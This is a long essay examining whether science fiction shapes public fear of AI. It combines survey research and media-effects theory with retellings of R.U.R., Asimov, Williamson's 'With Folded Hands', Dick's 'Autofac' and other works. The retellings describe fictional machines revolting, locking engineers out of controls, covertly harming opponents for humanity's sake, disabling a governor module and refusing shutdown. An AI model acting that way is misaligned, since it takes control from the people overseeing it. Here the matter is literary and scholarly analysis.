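# Self-aware industrial machines in science fiction and public fear of AI

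## The claim that science fiction shapes fear of AI, and how it can be tested

Science fiction has told stories about intelligent machines at work for more than a century. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers rebel against their masters. Later examples include HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship and kills members of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the military network that controls the killing machines in the *Terminator* films. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now an everyday product and a subject for legislators. Many commentators believe that these stories still influence what people fear about AI, and that those fears affect how governments treat it.

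The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, set out this view in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a joint project with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge that drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts. The report argues that most people know little about how AI works, so they rely on the applications they have used and the stories they encounter. In the English-speaking West, those stories tend to feature humanlike machines and extreme outcomes. False hopes may then inflate a bubble and steer research money towards whatever is prominent. False fears may distract from less dramatic problems that already exist, such as biased automated decisions, and may lead to rules that hold back useful technology. Policymakers may respond to public reactions to these stories or be swayed by the stories themselves.

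In evidence from the workshops, an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles found that control, or its loss, was a recurring motif in films about AI. Members of the public had raised the same theme in the Royal Society's earlier discussions of machine learning. This match would be expected if films influence public fears, but also if screenwriters write about what already worries people.

The report says only that stories "can" affect confidence and "may" contribute to misinformed debate, and its list of further research includes studies of press coverage and a large survey of science fiction's influence on AI researchers. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society news release that launched the report, goes further. It contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat from Japanese fiction, and calls for more diverse portrayals "to secure public confidence"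 in AI. This would work only if existing portrayals are part of what undermines confidence.

Ed Finn, the founding director of Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination, worries more that science fiction misdirects people's attention. In New America's *Arizona State University and OTI Launch "AI Policy Futures"* (2018), Finn said that stories "exert a powerful influence" on thinking about technology, and that people who keep looking over their shoulders for killer robots are not looking ahead to the outcomes they might want. Finn also argued in a *New York Times* essay, "Don't Be Scared of Killer Robots", that "the stories we tell influence the decisions we make" about how AI systems should operate. Finn's project planned to publish new stories, on the same assumption that stories influence people. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes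 shape military AI*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru likewise credits pop culture with a "huge power" over people's thinking.

In political debate, people often use the phrase more loosely. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed predictions of human extinction and mass unemployment as "science fiction", meaning that they are untrue. Whether films gave people these ideas is a separate question, because a prediction can be true or false regardless of whether it first appeared in a film.

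### The opposite view

Some researchers think that people fear AI for reasons of their own and that fiction supplies only the imagery. In a reply to Finn in Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young drew on their own survey experiment about autonomous weapons. They argued that Americans' opposition comes more from "legitimate fears over the weapons themselves" than from campaigners' scary language. Few of their respondents gave science fiction as a reason, and most raised moral, philosophical or tactical objections. Carpenter and Young did allow that science fiction might influence committed fans.

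Broader polling is consistent with this. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025, and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports the main reasons this group gave in their own words. The most common, at 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. Another 18% cited damage to accurate information, 17% cited people's ability to control AI, and 11% cited crime and other misuse. Control, the theme closest to the *Terminator* films, was therefore the main reason for about one in ten of all adults surveyed. The answer Pew chose to illustrate this theme was about slow regulators and did not mention rebellious machines.

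The science fiction writer Ted Chiang said in an interview excerpted in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. The Royal Society had noticed something similar in the dispute over genetically modified crops, which became a "lightning rod" for anger about corporate power and globalisation.

People's own accounts of why they fear AI cannot settle whether science fiction shapes that fear. People can say what worries them far more easily than where the worry came from, and they tend to think the media influence others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. The subject of a worry is also a poor guide to its origin. The fear that relying on AI will make people less capable, for example, could come from concerns about schooling or from fiction such as E. M. Forster's "The Machine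 Stops", in which people depend wholly on a machine until it fails.

### Terms

In fiction, *industrial AI* is a machine built to do work or manage it, such as a manufactured labourer, an automated factory, or the computer of a ship, mine or company. *Autonomy* is acting without step-by-step human direction, and it does not require consciousness. *Self-awareness*, in these stories, is a machine's knowledge that it is a being with its own interests.

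An invented copper mine shows that a machine can be industrial, autonomous or self-aware without being either of the others. At the rock face, a digging machine recognises ore but makes each cut only when an operator orders it, so it is industrial but neither autonomous nor self-aware. In the canteen, a toy dog that the miners keep for fun steers itself around the chairs. It is autonomous, but it has no job and no notion of itself. In the owner's study, a talking head built as a curiosity knows that it exists and does not want to be switched off, but it can say only the words someone orders it to say. It is self-aware, but neither industrial nor autonomous.

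If the digging machine's stop button fails in the middle of a cut, the miners face a *loss of control*, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop a machine. The digger has no more of a mind than before. Much of the present debate concerns a more dramatic version. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil describe concerns about power-seeking intelligences seizing critical infrastructure or control of humanity as a whole. Films often combine loss of control with self-awareness, showing a machine that becomes conscious, acts for itself and cannot be stopped. A viewer who finds the self-awareness absurd may then dismiss the rest, which does not depend on it.

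*AI risk perception* is how likely and how bad a person thinks harms from AI are, including job loss, surveillance and human extinction. *Support for AI* is how much a person favours developing or funding it. It needs a separate measure because many people fear a technology and still want their country to build it.

### Four ways a story might work on its audience

Media researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and they predict different things.

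**Cultivation** theory holds that years of exposure to a medium's usual portrayals gradually shape what viewers believe about the world. George Gerbner and colleagues developed it for television, which they called "a centralized system of storytelling". Applied to AI, it predicts that the more portrayals of hostile machines people have seen over the years, the more dangerous they will think real ones are, and that any single film will have little effect. The prediction also requires the portrayals to agree with one another, because an audience that sees as many loyal robots as murderous ones gets no consistent message. Streaming makes the theory harder to apply, since viewers now choose their own mix of shows, and researchers often study the viewing of one genre instead of television as a whole.

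*Agenda-setting, priming, and framing* (Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke, 2016) defines **priming** as the process by which an idea's salience becomes the basis for judgement. Priming is quick and does not require people to learn anything from a film. A pollster who asks about the *Terminator* films just before asking about military robots may get more worried answers than one who asks about the robots first. The effect should fade as people stop thinking about the films, and it should be weak in people who have no such film to remember.

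**Framing** means presenting an issue through one storyline. A journalist can describe the same hospital software as social progress or as Pandora's box, and the theory predicts that readers of the two versions will judge it differently, even if they have seen no relevant film. Fiction would influence readers indirectly, by supplying plots for journalists and campaigners to borrow. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) place framing and priming in a stage of research that expected effects to be potentially strong but heavily dependent on the audience's predispositions. The average effect could therefore be near zero even if the frame considerably changes some readers' judgments.

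**Transportation** is mental and emotional absorption in a story. Researchers think it makes people less inclined to argue with the story. In this account, how absorbed viewers are in one film matters more than how many films they watch. If two people watch the same film, the more absorbed one should shift further towards seeing machines as the film portrays them. A moving story about a gentle robot should therefore reduce fear.

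There is some reason to expect modest effects from any of these. *Is time of the essence?*, a meta-analysis of seven major media-effects theories covering 525,670 participants, found that effect sizes have declined over time.

### The four links in the chain

For stories to produce a lasting fear of AI, four things have to happen:

1. The stories carry a message about intelligent machines, for example that they will turn on their makers.
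2. People meet the message, by watching or reading, or second-hand through a joke or a news photograph.
3. They believe it of real AI, instead of leaving it in the story.
4. Their judgement of risk changes, so that harm seems likelier or worse than it did before.

The chain can break at any link. Millions of people know what Skynet is, but that establishes only the second link, and only for that story. A viewer may enjoy HAL as they would a fictional ghost, without reaching the third link. Someone else may accept that machines could rebel in two hundred years but worry no more than before, because they are more concerned that they will probably lose their job next spring. Priming can bypass the chain by changing a person's answer about risk without changing their beliefs, but the effect is temporary.

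The arguments of Finn and the Royal Society also depend on public judgement influencing the decisions of governments and companies. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) makes this link plausible by arguing that beliefs influence AI regulation especially strongly because the technology is new, fast-moving and poorly understood, even by experts. But legislators can respond to public fear whatever its source, so a law that follows public fear is not evidence that films caused it.

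### Why a link between viewing and fear is not enough

The easiest way to test the claim is to ask people how much science fiction they watch and how much they fear AI, then look for a correlation. A correlation would not show that science fiction causes the fear, because viewers choose what they watch. They often choose science fiction because they already like technology or enjoy imagining its disasters. Fear may lead people to watch science fiction, as when someone uneasy about AI looks for films that take the unease seriously. Age and sex can also affect both what people watch and how much they fear AI.

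A hypothetical example shows how much the last problem can distort results. Suppose that 80 of 100 younger adults watch science fiction, and 20% of both viewers and non-viewers in this group fear AI. Of 100 older adults, 20 watch it, and 60% of both viewers and non-viewers fear AI. Watching has no effect on fear in either group. Yet 28% of all viewers are afraid (16 younger and 12 older people out of 100), compared with 52% of all non-viewers (4 younger and 48 older people out of 100). An analyst who ignored age would wrongly conclude that science fiction reduces fear of AI.

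Comparing people of the same age removes this false impression, and researchers routinely adjust for age, sex, education and similar traits. But they cannot adjust for traits they did not measure, such as a childhood love of gadgets. Such traits can also hide a real effect. If technology enthusiasts are especially likely to watch frightening films, the films could make each of them slightly more afraid and still leave them less afraid than other people.

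### What each kind of evidence can test

| Evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of many works | Link 1: what message the stories carry, and how consistently | Whether anyone takes the message in |
| Cross-sectional survey (questions people once) | Link 2, and whether viewers differ from non-viewers | Which came first, the viewing or the attitude |
| Panel survey (questions the same people again later) | Whether earlier viewing precedes a change in belief or fear: links 3 and 4 | Whether something else caused both |
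| Experiment with random assignment | Links 3 and 4: whether a story, image or phrase changes beliefs or judgements | Whether the change lasts, or happens outside the study |
| Focus groups and interviews | Links 2 and 3: which stories people bring up, and whether they treat them as evidence | How common this is, and what they would think without the stories |
| News coverage and political cases | Link 2, and how journalists, campaigners and officials use the stories | Whether the stories changed any decision |

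Random assignment deals with self-selection because chance, rather than taste, decides who sees the film. It works well for testing priming, framing and transportation, whose effects should appear within minutes. But researchers cannot assign people to twenty years of different television, so the evidence for cultivation, the slowest of the proposed mechanisms, has to come largely from surveys, where self-selection is hardest to rule out.

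## Stories of manufactured workers that revolt

### Butler's machines take over without rebelling

In June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman who was then farming sheep in the colony. He applied the theory of evolution, which Darwin had published four years earlier, to levers, clocks and steam engines. In his account, usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection, because people improve the machines that serve them best and let the others die out. He thought watches might one day replace clocks in this way. He wrote that each improvement adds to a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will serve machines as intellect has served humans, and that people will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

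Butler's letter is mock-solemn in tone, but it describes people losing control to machines that are not hostile and do not rebel. Butler expects the machines to treat people kindly because they will need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. The machines gain power because more and more people spend their working lives tending and developing them. Butler ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

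The letter grew into three chapters of a satirical novel, as Butler explains in the preface to *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator visits a country that has banned machinery and translates the treatise that led to the ban. Its author argues that consciousness once arose on a planet that had none, so it could arise again in machines. Nobody can say where it begins, since even a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the light. But the treatise locates the danger mostly in competition and dependence. People who don't improve their machines fall behind those who do, and people stripped of all machines and the knowledge to rebuild them would be extinct in six weeks. Most people will accept being overtaken by machines if each step brings them better food and clothing for less money. The only revolt in the story is by the Erewhonians, who destroy all the inventions of the previous 271 years.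 Their civil war over machines is said to have killed half of them.

### The cheapest possible worker

The machines in Čapek's *R.U.R.* are workers called "Robots". The name comes from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, as the technology analyst John Jordan explains in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*. A factory on a remote island makes the Robots from an artificial living substance rather than metal, spins their nerves in a mill and ships them by the thousand.

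In the 1923 English stage version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the factory's general manager, Harry Domin, explains its robots to a visitor, Helena Glory. Old Rossum, a physiologist, discovered the substance they are made from and wanted to build a man to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, saw a business opportunity. He reasoned that the best worker is the cheapest, "the one whose requirements are the smallest", and removed every ability that did not contribute to work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano.

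The managers say proudly that one Robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food, and that the price has fallen from $10,000 to $150 in fifteen years. Busman, who runs the commercial side, says that factories will collapse if they do not buy Robots at once. Alquist, the head of construction, objects that every worker in the world will be unemployed. Domin agrees, but promises that within ten years goods will be practically free and nobody will have to work.

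Robots feel almost nothing, so they break their fingers in machinery without noticing. Dr. Gall, the company's head of research, is developing pain nerves for them "for industrial reasons", as automatic protection against damage. When Helena asks whether this will make the Robots happier, Gall says it will make them less happy but technically more perfect.

Some Robots already have fits in which they drop everything and gnash their teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp" and destroy the affected Robots in a stamping mill. Domin considers it a flaw in the mechanism, while Helena thinks it is a sign of a soul. The historian Tobias Higbie, in *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (2012), describes the cramp as an unintended result of the pain nerves. The order of events in the play does not support this, since the managers are already scrapping Robots for the cramp while Gall is still working on the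 nerves. The first signs of refusal, if that is what they are, therefore appear in the cheap, unfeeling model.

### How the Robots take the factory

The next act takes place ten years later, when Helena is married to Domin. American workers have attacked the Robots that replaced them, and people have armed the Robots against the workers. Governments have since used Robots as soldiers. A newspaper reports that Robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, and Helena assumes their commander ordered it. People have stopped having children. Universities petition for limits on Robot production, but the company's shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering Robots. Gall says nobody dares to call for production to stop completely, because having Robots do the work is so convenient.

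Gall has meanwhile secretly altered a few hundred Robots. Helena had asked him to give them souls, hoping that they would not hate people if they were a little more human. He told her that he could change only their physiology, and he mainly changed their "irritability". One of the altered Robots, Radius, smashes statues, refuses to work and announces that he wants to be master over people. Gall tests him by describing the stamping mill and finds that his heart flutters with fear, though in the first act an ordinary Robot called Sulla was willing to be cut open. A strict company rule requires the destruction of any Robot that has had an attack, but Helena gets Radius exempted, and he goes on to lead the assault on the island.

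The Robots form an organisation at Le Havre and win largely by seizing the world's firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. After a week without news, the managers see the mail boat arrive exactly on time and celebrate, because they think the revolt has failed. Domin, who ordered a gunboat six months earlier because "there were signs", is already planning new factories in every country. They will make "National Robots" that hate Robots from other factories, so that they can never unite. But the Robots have sent the boat, and it carries only leaflets with orders for Robots everywhere to kill all humans, spare the factories, railways and mines, and return to work.

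The managers hope to trade old Rossum's formula, without which nobody can make new Robots, for their lives, but Helena burned both copies that morning to try to close the factory. Busman tries to buy the Robots off with half a billion in cash and dies on the managers' electric fence. When the Robots storm the house, they spare only Alquist, because "He works with his hands like the Robots." Although they recognise him as a fellow worker, Radius immediately orders him to build for them and serve them.

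### What causes the revolt

During the siege, the characters disagree about who is to blame for the revolt. Hallemeier, who trains the Robots, blames only the Robots. Alquist blames everyone who worked for profit and progress, including himself. Gall blames his own alterations, since the Robots he changed are "aware of their superiority". Busman disagrees because Gall altered only about one Robot in a million. He blames the number of Robots, and says the company made so many because "it's the demand that controls the output."

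The computer scientist Susan Stepney reconciles Gall's and Busman's accounts in *R.U.R. and the test of time*. Treating the Robots as actual machines, Stepney suggests that the few altered ones learned to hate and gave the order to kill, while hundreds of millions of unaltered ones obeyed. The leaflet fits this reading well, because it is written as a command with detailed instructions to be carried out on receipt. On this account, most of the killers are no more self-aware than Sulla and are dangerous because they obey. Stepney jokes that someone should have given them Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which Asimov did not publish until 1942.

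Awareness gives a few Robots a motive to revolt. Mass production and military sales make the revolt deadly, and the owners' incentives keep production going despite the warnings. If Gall had altered a few hundred Robots in a world that contained only a few thousand, his laboratory would have been dangerous, but humanity would probably have survived.

Mistreatment is harder to establish as a cause of the revolt. The audience sees plenty of it, including the casual offer to dissect Sulla, but Radius never mentions it in the 1923 stage version. He complains that humans are weaker and less skilful than Robots and do nothing but talk. In the epilogue, when Alquist asks why the Robots destroyed humanity, Radius says that they had learned everything and could do everything. Radius, whom Helena had put to work in the library, adds that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate, and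 tells Alquist to "Read history."

Other versions give the Robots more of a grievance, so two people who remember different reasons for the revolt may both be right about the play they saw. In the victory speech that Jordan quotes, Radius says that mankind "gave us too little life. We wanted more life." The characters differ too. David Wyllie's translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.* lists a Robot named Damon who does not appear in the stage version.

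In the epilogue, set a year after their victory, the Robots have taken over the factory but kept its purpose. They have mined a billion tons of coal, run nine million spindles day and night, and run out of room for what they make. Alquist asks whom it is for. They had thought it was for future generations, but they cannot make any more Robots, and all of them will be dead within twenty years. Alquist then finds two altered Robots, Primus and a female Robot also named Helena, who each offer to die in the other's place. He sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. Unlike Sulla, who was indifferent to death, and Radius, who feared it, Primus and Helena each fear the other's death more than their own. Stepney points out that the play never explains how love would enable them to have children.

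### Workers or machines

The play opened in New York in October 1922, five years after the Russian Revolution. Higbie shows that responses to it divided along class lines. Mainstream reviewers tended to side with the human characters. John Corbin of the *New York Times* wrote that the true enemy of civilisation was "the mechanized human being". Another critic saw the Robots as symbols of a proletariat whose numbers threatened civilisation's finer values. William Perlman, a *Times* reader in Brooklyn, blamed philanthropy. He wrote that employers told workers not to think, while reformers built them libraries that made them want better things.

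Writers in the labour press were more inclined to identify with the Robots. In a magazine of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, Rosa Knuuti explained that the "people" the Robots kill are the ruling class. The electrical workers' journal said that the Robots "rebelled, formed a union, took over the world". Union writers also liked the sentimental ending, which most other critics hated. *Labor Age*, a left-wing magazine, recommended the play but thought it gave a weak answer to the question of how workers could rule once they had won.

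Higbie's evidence comes mainly from people who wrote for newspapers and union journals, so it cannot show how opinion divided among ordinary theatregoers. It does show that people could take opposite messages from the same plot. Someone who already feared organised labour could leave the theatre more afraid of it, while a union member might leave encouraged, and neither reaction was necessarily about machines.

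During the next decade, robots became machines in the public imagination. The Robots in the first New York production had plain uniforms and angular haircuts, while those in the 1929 production had riveted helmets. In January 1929 a British showman brought to New York a metal automaton with "R.U.R." across its chest, and in 1931 the musicians' union used a robot to attack the recorded music that was replacing its members in cinemas. In 1933 the *New York Times* remarked that the word had once meant men reduced to machines and now meant machines raised almost to the level of men. Higbie connects the change to fears of automation during the Depression and argues that it largely ended the association between robots and rebellious workers, with robots now seen as a threat to workers' jobs.

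*R.U.R.* is arguably about human labour. According to the online guide *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Čapek complained that London critics had paid too much attention to his device, and said he "was much more interested in men than in Robots". Helena mistakes Sulla for a woman and then the managers for Robots, a joke that depends on the two being hard to tell apart. Even Stepney, who reads the Robots literally for most of the essay, concludes that they are metaphors. Apart from the Robots, technology in Čapek's future has not advanced, and people still travel to the island by ship and send telegrams.

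The plot of Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* supports reading it as a play about machines. An engineer secretly changes a product, its users employ it in ways its makers do not control, and a manager's wife overrides a safety rule out of pity. Competition keeps the factory running after the people in charge have seen the danger. None of this requires the Robots to stand for human workers, and much of it resembles Samuel Butler's argument about machinery.

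The two readings lead to different judgements of Helena. If the Robots are workers, she is right to want wages and freedom for them, and the managers' amusement is damning. If they are machines, her kindness helps cause human extinction, because she has Gall alter them and then saves the most dangerous one from destruction. Perlman's letter complicates this by applying the second judgement to real workers. A familiar argument against educating the poor was that education makes servants dangerous. The same argument survives in stories about machines, which no longer mention the poor.

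### What later works change

In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), the workers who revolt are human, and a robot incites them. They run the machines beneath a rich city, and a woman named Maria urges them to wait peacefully for a mediator. The city's ruler has the inventor Rotwang give his robot Maria's face so that it can discredit her. Rotwang, who has a grudge against the ruler, uses the robot to wreck the city. It gets the workers to smash the machines, which floods their own homes, and they burn it at the stake. The robot has no grievance of its own and acts for its maker throughout. The danger in the film is that a powerful man could use a convincing imitation of a trusted person to manipulate a crowd.

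In Michael Crichton's *Westworld* (1973), the robots work in a holiday resort where guests pay to shoot them and sleep with them. Faults spread from robot to robot like an infection. The chief supervisor admits that computers designed some of the machines and that the staff do not know exactly how they work. A robot gunslinger, built to lose every duel, starts to win and hunts a guest through the park. When the technicians cut the power, the robots keep running on their batteries, and the technicians suffocate in their sealed control room. Nothing in the film establishes that the gunslinger knows what the guests have done to it, though viewers may feel that they deserve the violence. In the television series of the same name (2016–2022), the robots begin to remember what guests did to them, and their violence becomes a slave revolt.

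This change from film to series isolates the idea that connects many of these stories, which is that nobody can wrong a machine until it becomes self-aware. Ordinary facts of its working life, such as having an owner and being scrapped when it fails, then become injuries. These injuries give the machine a reason to resist, which makes it more dangerous and also gives it a claim to justice.

Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982) relies on this idea. The Tyrell Corporation makes replicants, artificial people who do slave labour in space colonies. After a mutiny, the authorities ban them from Earth, and special police kill any who return. The company's designers expected replicants to develop emotions after a few years, so they limited their lives to four. Roy Batty, a combat model, comes back to make Tyrell, the head of the company, extend his life, and kills him after learning that this is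 impossible. Batty's demand is close to the line that Jordan quotes from *R.U.R.*, and Jordan counts the replicants among the Robots' descendants. Batty is frightening, but his grievance is reasonable, and in his last minutes he saves Deckard, the policeman sent to kill him, from a fatal fall. A viewer could leave the film more afraid of artificial people, more sympathetic to them or angrier at the company that made them, and a survey that asked only about fear would miss the last two reactions.

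Higbie argues that work has become a background detail in most modern robot stories, which focus on shootouts. The Cylons of the recent *Battlestar Galactica* series began as mechanical servants, but they look sleek and corporate, and the struggling humans are the working-class heroes. In *Moon* (2009), one of Higbie's exceptions, a man who runs a lunar mine discovers that he is a clone with implanted memories and a short lifespan, one of a series the company uses up. He and a second clone arrange for one of them to reach Earth, and that clone exposes the company.

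Martha Wells's Murderbot stories, which began with *All Systems Red* (2017), also deal with the worker's employer. The narrator is a security unit, part machine and part cloned tissue, that a company rents out to protect its customers. It has secretly disabled its governor module, a device that punishes disobedience, and named itself Murderbot. "I could have become a mass murderer after I hacked my governor module," it begins, but it discovered it could watch television serials instead. It keeps doing its job, partly because the company would destroy it if anyone found out about the hack, and it comes to care about some of the scientists it protects.

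The name Murderbot refers to a massacre at a mine, where the unit killed dozens of people while its governor module was still in place. In the second novella, *Artificial Condition* (2018), it learns that malicious software from a rival mining operation caused the killings. It had disabled the module so that nobody could make it do such a thing again. In *R.U.R.* the managers believe that an obedient Robot is safe and a self-willed one is defective. Wells reverses this by making outside control the reason the unit killed.

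In the 2025 Apple TV+ television version, the unit, played by Alexander Skarsgård, still frees itself and does not revolt. At the end of the first season, the company takes the unit back, erases its memory and returns it to work. The scientists recover it and offer it a home with them as a free person, but it leaves because it wants to work out for itself what to do next.

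## Stories of factories and workplace computers that follow their orders too far

Many machines in science fiction also cause trouble by carrying on with their work. Such a machine may not be self-aware, and nobody has to mistreat it. It keeps following its makers' instruction in a situation they did not foresee, or it follows a second instruction that the people around it do not know about.

Kinder treatment might have prevented the revolt in *R.U.R.*, but it would not stop a factory from using up the world's minerals to make things nobody ordered. That would take better instructions or a working off switch. Unlike a rebelling machine, one that follows orders too far doesn't have to want anything for itself and only has to be good at its job. Some famous stories contain both revolt and excessive obedience, and HAL in *2001* is especially hard to classify.

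### Asimov's robots and the gaps in their rules

Isaac Asimov's robots obey three laws, which he first stated in "Runaround" (1942). Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

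Asimov said that he devised the laws, with help from the editor John W. Campbell, in response to people's fear of robots, which he called the "Frankenstein complex". SF Encyclopedia's *Robots* finds little evidence of this fear in the robot stories of around 1940, many of which were sentimental. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for information technologists published in 1993–94, Roger Clarke describes the laws as primarily a literary device, inconsistent and ambiguous enough to supply the conflict for a great many stories. Clarke asked whether any set of rules could reliably control semi-autonomous machines in the real world.

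In "Reason" (1941), collected in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), the engineers Powell and Donovan work on a space station that beams solar energy to Earth, and they assemble a robot called QT-1, or Cutie, to run it without them. Cutie is self-aware. It reasons from "I, myself, exist, because I think" to the conclusion that soft creatures who lose consciousness every night cannot have built something better than themselves. It decides that the station's Energy Converter is its creator and persuades the other robots to worship it. After Donovan spits on the machinery, Cutie bars both men from the controls. It gently tells them that they have lost their function and promises them food, clothing and shelter for as long as they live.

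If an approaching electron storm knocks the beam out of focus, the beam will burn populated parts of Earth. Cutie holds the beam perfectly steady, believing it is only keeping some dials where the Master wants them. The engineers realise that Cutie has been following the First Law without knowing it. It can control the beam better than they can, so shutting them out protects people on Earth. They leave its religion alone and wonder whether other robots could use it. Their complete loss of control causes no harm, but they learn this only after the storm has passed.

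"Little Lost Robot" (1947) is about a small change to the First Law. Scientists at an asteroid research base work near radiation that people can tolerate for a while but that quickly destroys robots. Ordinary robots keep trying to rescue them, so the company supplies some that may not injure a human but may let one come to harm. An irritated scientist tells one of these robots, Nestor 10, to "Go lose yourself". Shmoop's *I, Robot "Little Lost Robot" Summary* explains that his swearing made this a very strong order. Nestor 10 obeys by hiding among 62 other robots that look exactly like it.

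Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, works out how the change could let a robot kill. It could drop a heavy weight above someone, and this would not count as causing an injury because the robot would know that it could catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, nothing would oblige the robot to catch it. Calvin finds Nestor 10 by staging an accident in which only a robot with its training would know that the radiation was harmless and come to save her. It then attacks her, because it has come to believe that staying hidden would prove its superiority, and her colleagues destroy it with gamma rays. The robot took an insult as an order to hide, and it comes close to revolt because the order has given it a contest that it wants to win.

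In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers known as the Machines manage the world economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small faults. LitCharts' *I, Robot* lists a Mexican canal that is two months late, mercury mines at Almaden that are producing too little and a hydroponics plant that is laying people off. The faults tend to hurt people connected with the Society for Humanity, which, in Deseret News's (2026) retelling, "seeks to take back the power". Byerley suspects its members of sabotage and wants to suppress the Society.

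Calvin tells Byerley that the Machines are doing it deliberately. They have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and have concluded that humanity would suffer without them. They therefore do their opponents a little harm, enough to deprive them of influence, and keep it secret to avoid resistance. Managers who disobey them achieve nothing, because the Machines allow for this in their next calculation. Byerley is horrified that people have lost any say in their future. Calvin replies that they never had any, because economic and environmental forces always decided it.

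Asimov leaves it unclear whether the Machines are self-aware, and Calvin welcomes their rule. In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, a computer called VIKI uses similar reasoning and sends robots to confine people to their homes, but the hero destroys it.

### Servants that nobody can dismiss

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947, four months after "Little Lost Robot". SF Encyclopedia links the darker mood of both stories to the atomic bomb. In Williamson's story, Underhill sells simple household robots in a small town, where a competitor opens a shop offering small black robots called humanoids. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They work for nothing, replace the police and the bank tellers, and put Underhill out of business. They then forbid any activity in which someone might get hurt. They also count unhappiness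 as harm, so they operate on the brains of people who resist, which leaves them cheerful.

The humanoids' directive tells them both to guard people and to obey them, and they let the duty to guard override the duty to obey. Asimov's laws rank the two duties the same way. SF Encyclopedia says that the humanoids take their mission "too literally", but this is only partly right, because a literal-minded servant would stop when told to.

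Their inventor, Sledge, designed the humanoids to be safe from human interference because one of his earlier discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet. This protection defeats him and Underhill when they try to destroy the centre that controls the humanoids. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up happy and remembers nothing of his former life. Underhill sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do. The humanoids show no ambition or resentment.

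In a 1991 interview, Williamson said he had been thinking about how well-intentioned inventions might have disastrous results. He also traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib for too long. The fear of smothering care in the story is therefore older than his interest in robots. He expanded the story into a novel, *The Humanoids*, whose ending, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Automation*, "decisively overturned the moral" of the original. Campbell may have suggested the change.

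### A factory network that cannot shut down

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac", published in *Galaxy* in November 1955, follows a group of people who repeatedly try to stop a machine. Early in a global war, the Institute of Applied Cybernetics set up a planetwide network of automatic factories, most of them underground, to keep civilians supplied. The war then destroyed the knowledge of how to give the network new orders. Five years later the fighting is over, but driverless trucks still bring the survivors food, clothes and razor blades.

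There is nothing wrong with the goods, but the survivors worry because the network has first claim on raw materials and has already exhausted half a dozen basic minerals. If it continues, they will have nothing left to rebuild their own industry with.

Three men, O'Neill, Perine and Morrison, try to get the network's attention. They smash a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. They put the second load back on the truck, and it tips it onto the road again. Then they drink some of the milk, spit it out in a show of disgust and receive a form asking them to state the defect. O'Neill expects the factory to test for any fault on the list and then ignore them, so he has Morrison write that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled", a phrase O'Neill has invented. The factory cannot interpret it and sends a representative.

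The representative is a roughly human-shaped machine. It warns them, in the recorded voice of a technician who is probably dead, that it is "not capable of conceptual thought". O'Neill tells it that "pizzled" describes a product made when nobody needs it. The representative replies that people need milk, that no cows are left and that the network controls all the equipment for making a substitute. When O'Neill asks it to shut down, it says this will happen only when "network production merely duplicates outside production". Its sampling finds no outside production, so the network keeps running.

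The rule made sense in wartime, when nobody would have wanted the food to stop before someone else could supply it. Its designers did not consider that the network itself might prevent anyone else from producing anything. The network will not give up the minerals and machines it holds until people have started their own factories, which they cannot do without those minerals and machines.

Morrison smashes the representative with a steel pipe. Repair machines collect the pieces, and an identical representative comes in and tells the people there that such damage is bad for them, because raw materials are running dangerously low. This gives O'Neill the idea of using tungsten, which the Pittsburgh and Detroit factories both lack, as bait. The settlements strip it from their surgical instruments, electrical switches and magnets, and pile it up where the two factories' territories overlap. Pittsburgh's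 machines arrive first and start carting it off, Detroit's ram them, and both factories soon send out weapons and recruit allies. The network suspends all deliveries.

Thirteen months later, the settlements are farming with handmade tools and trading by horse and cart. A flying bomb from the San Francisco factory follows an ore cart into the Kansas City factory and blows it up. O'Neill looks at his shabby town and asks whether this is what they wanted. Deep in the ruins, he and Morrison find a sealed level that still works. It shoots pellets into the sky, each containing microscopic machinery that builds a miniature factory where it lands.

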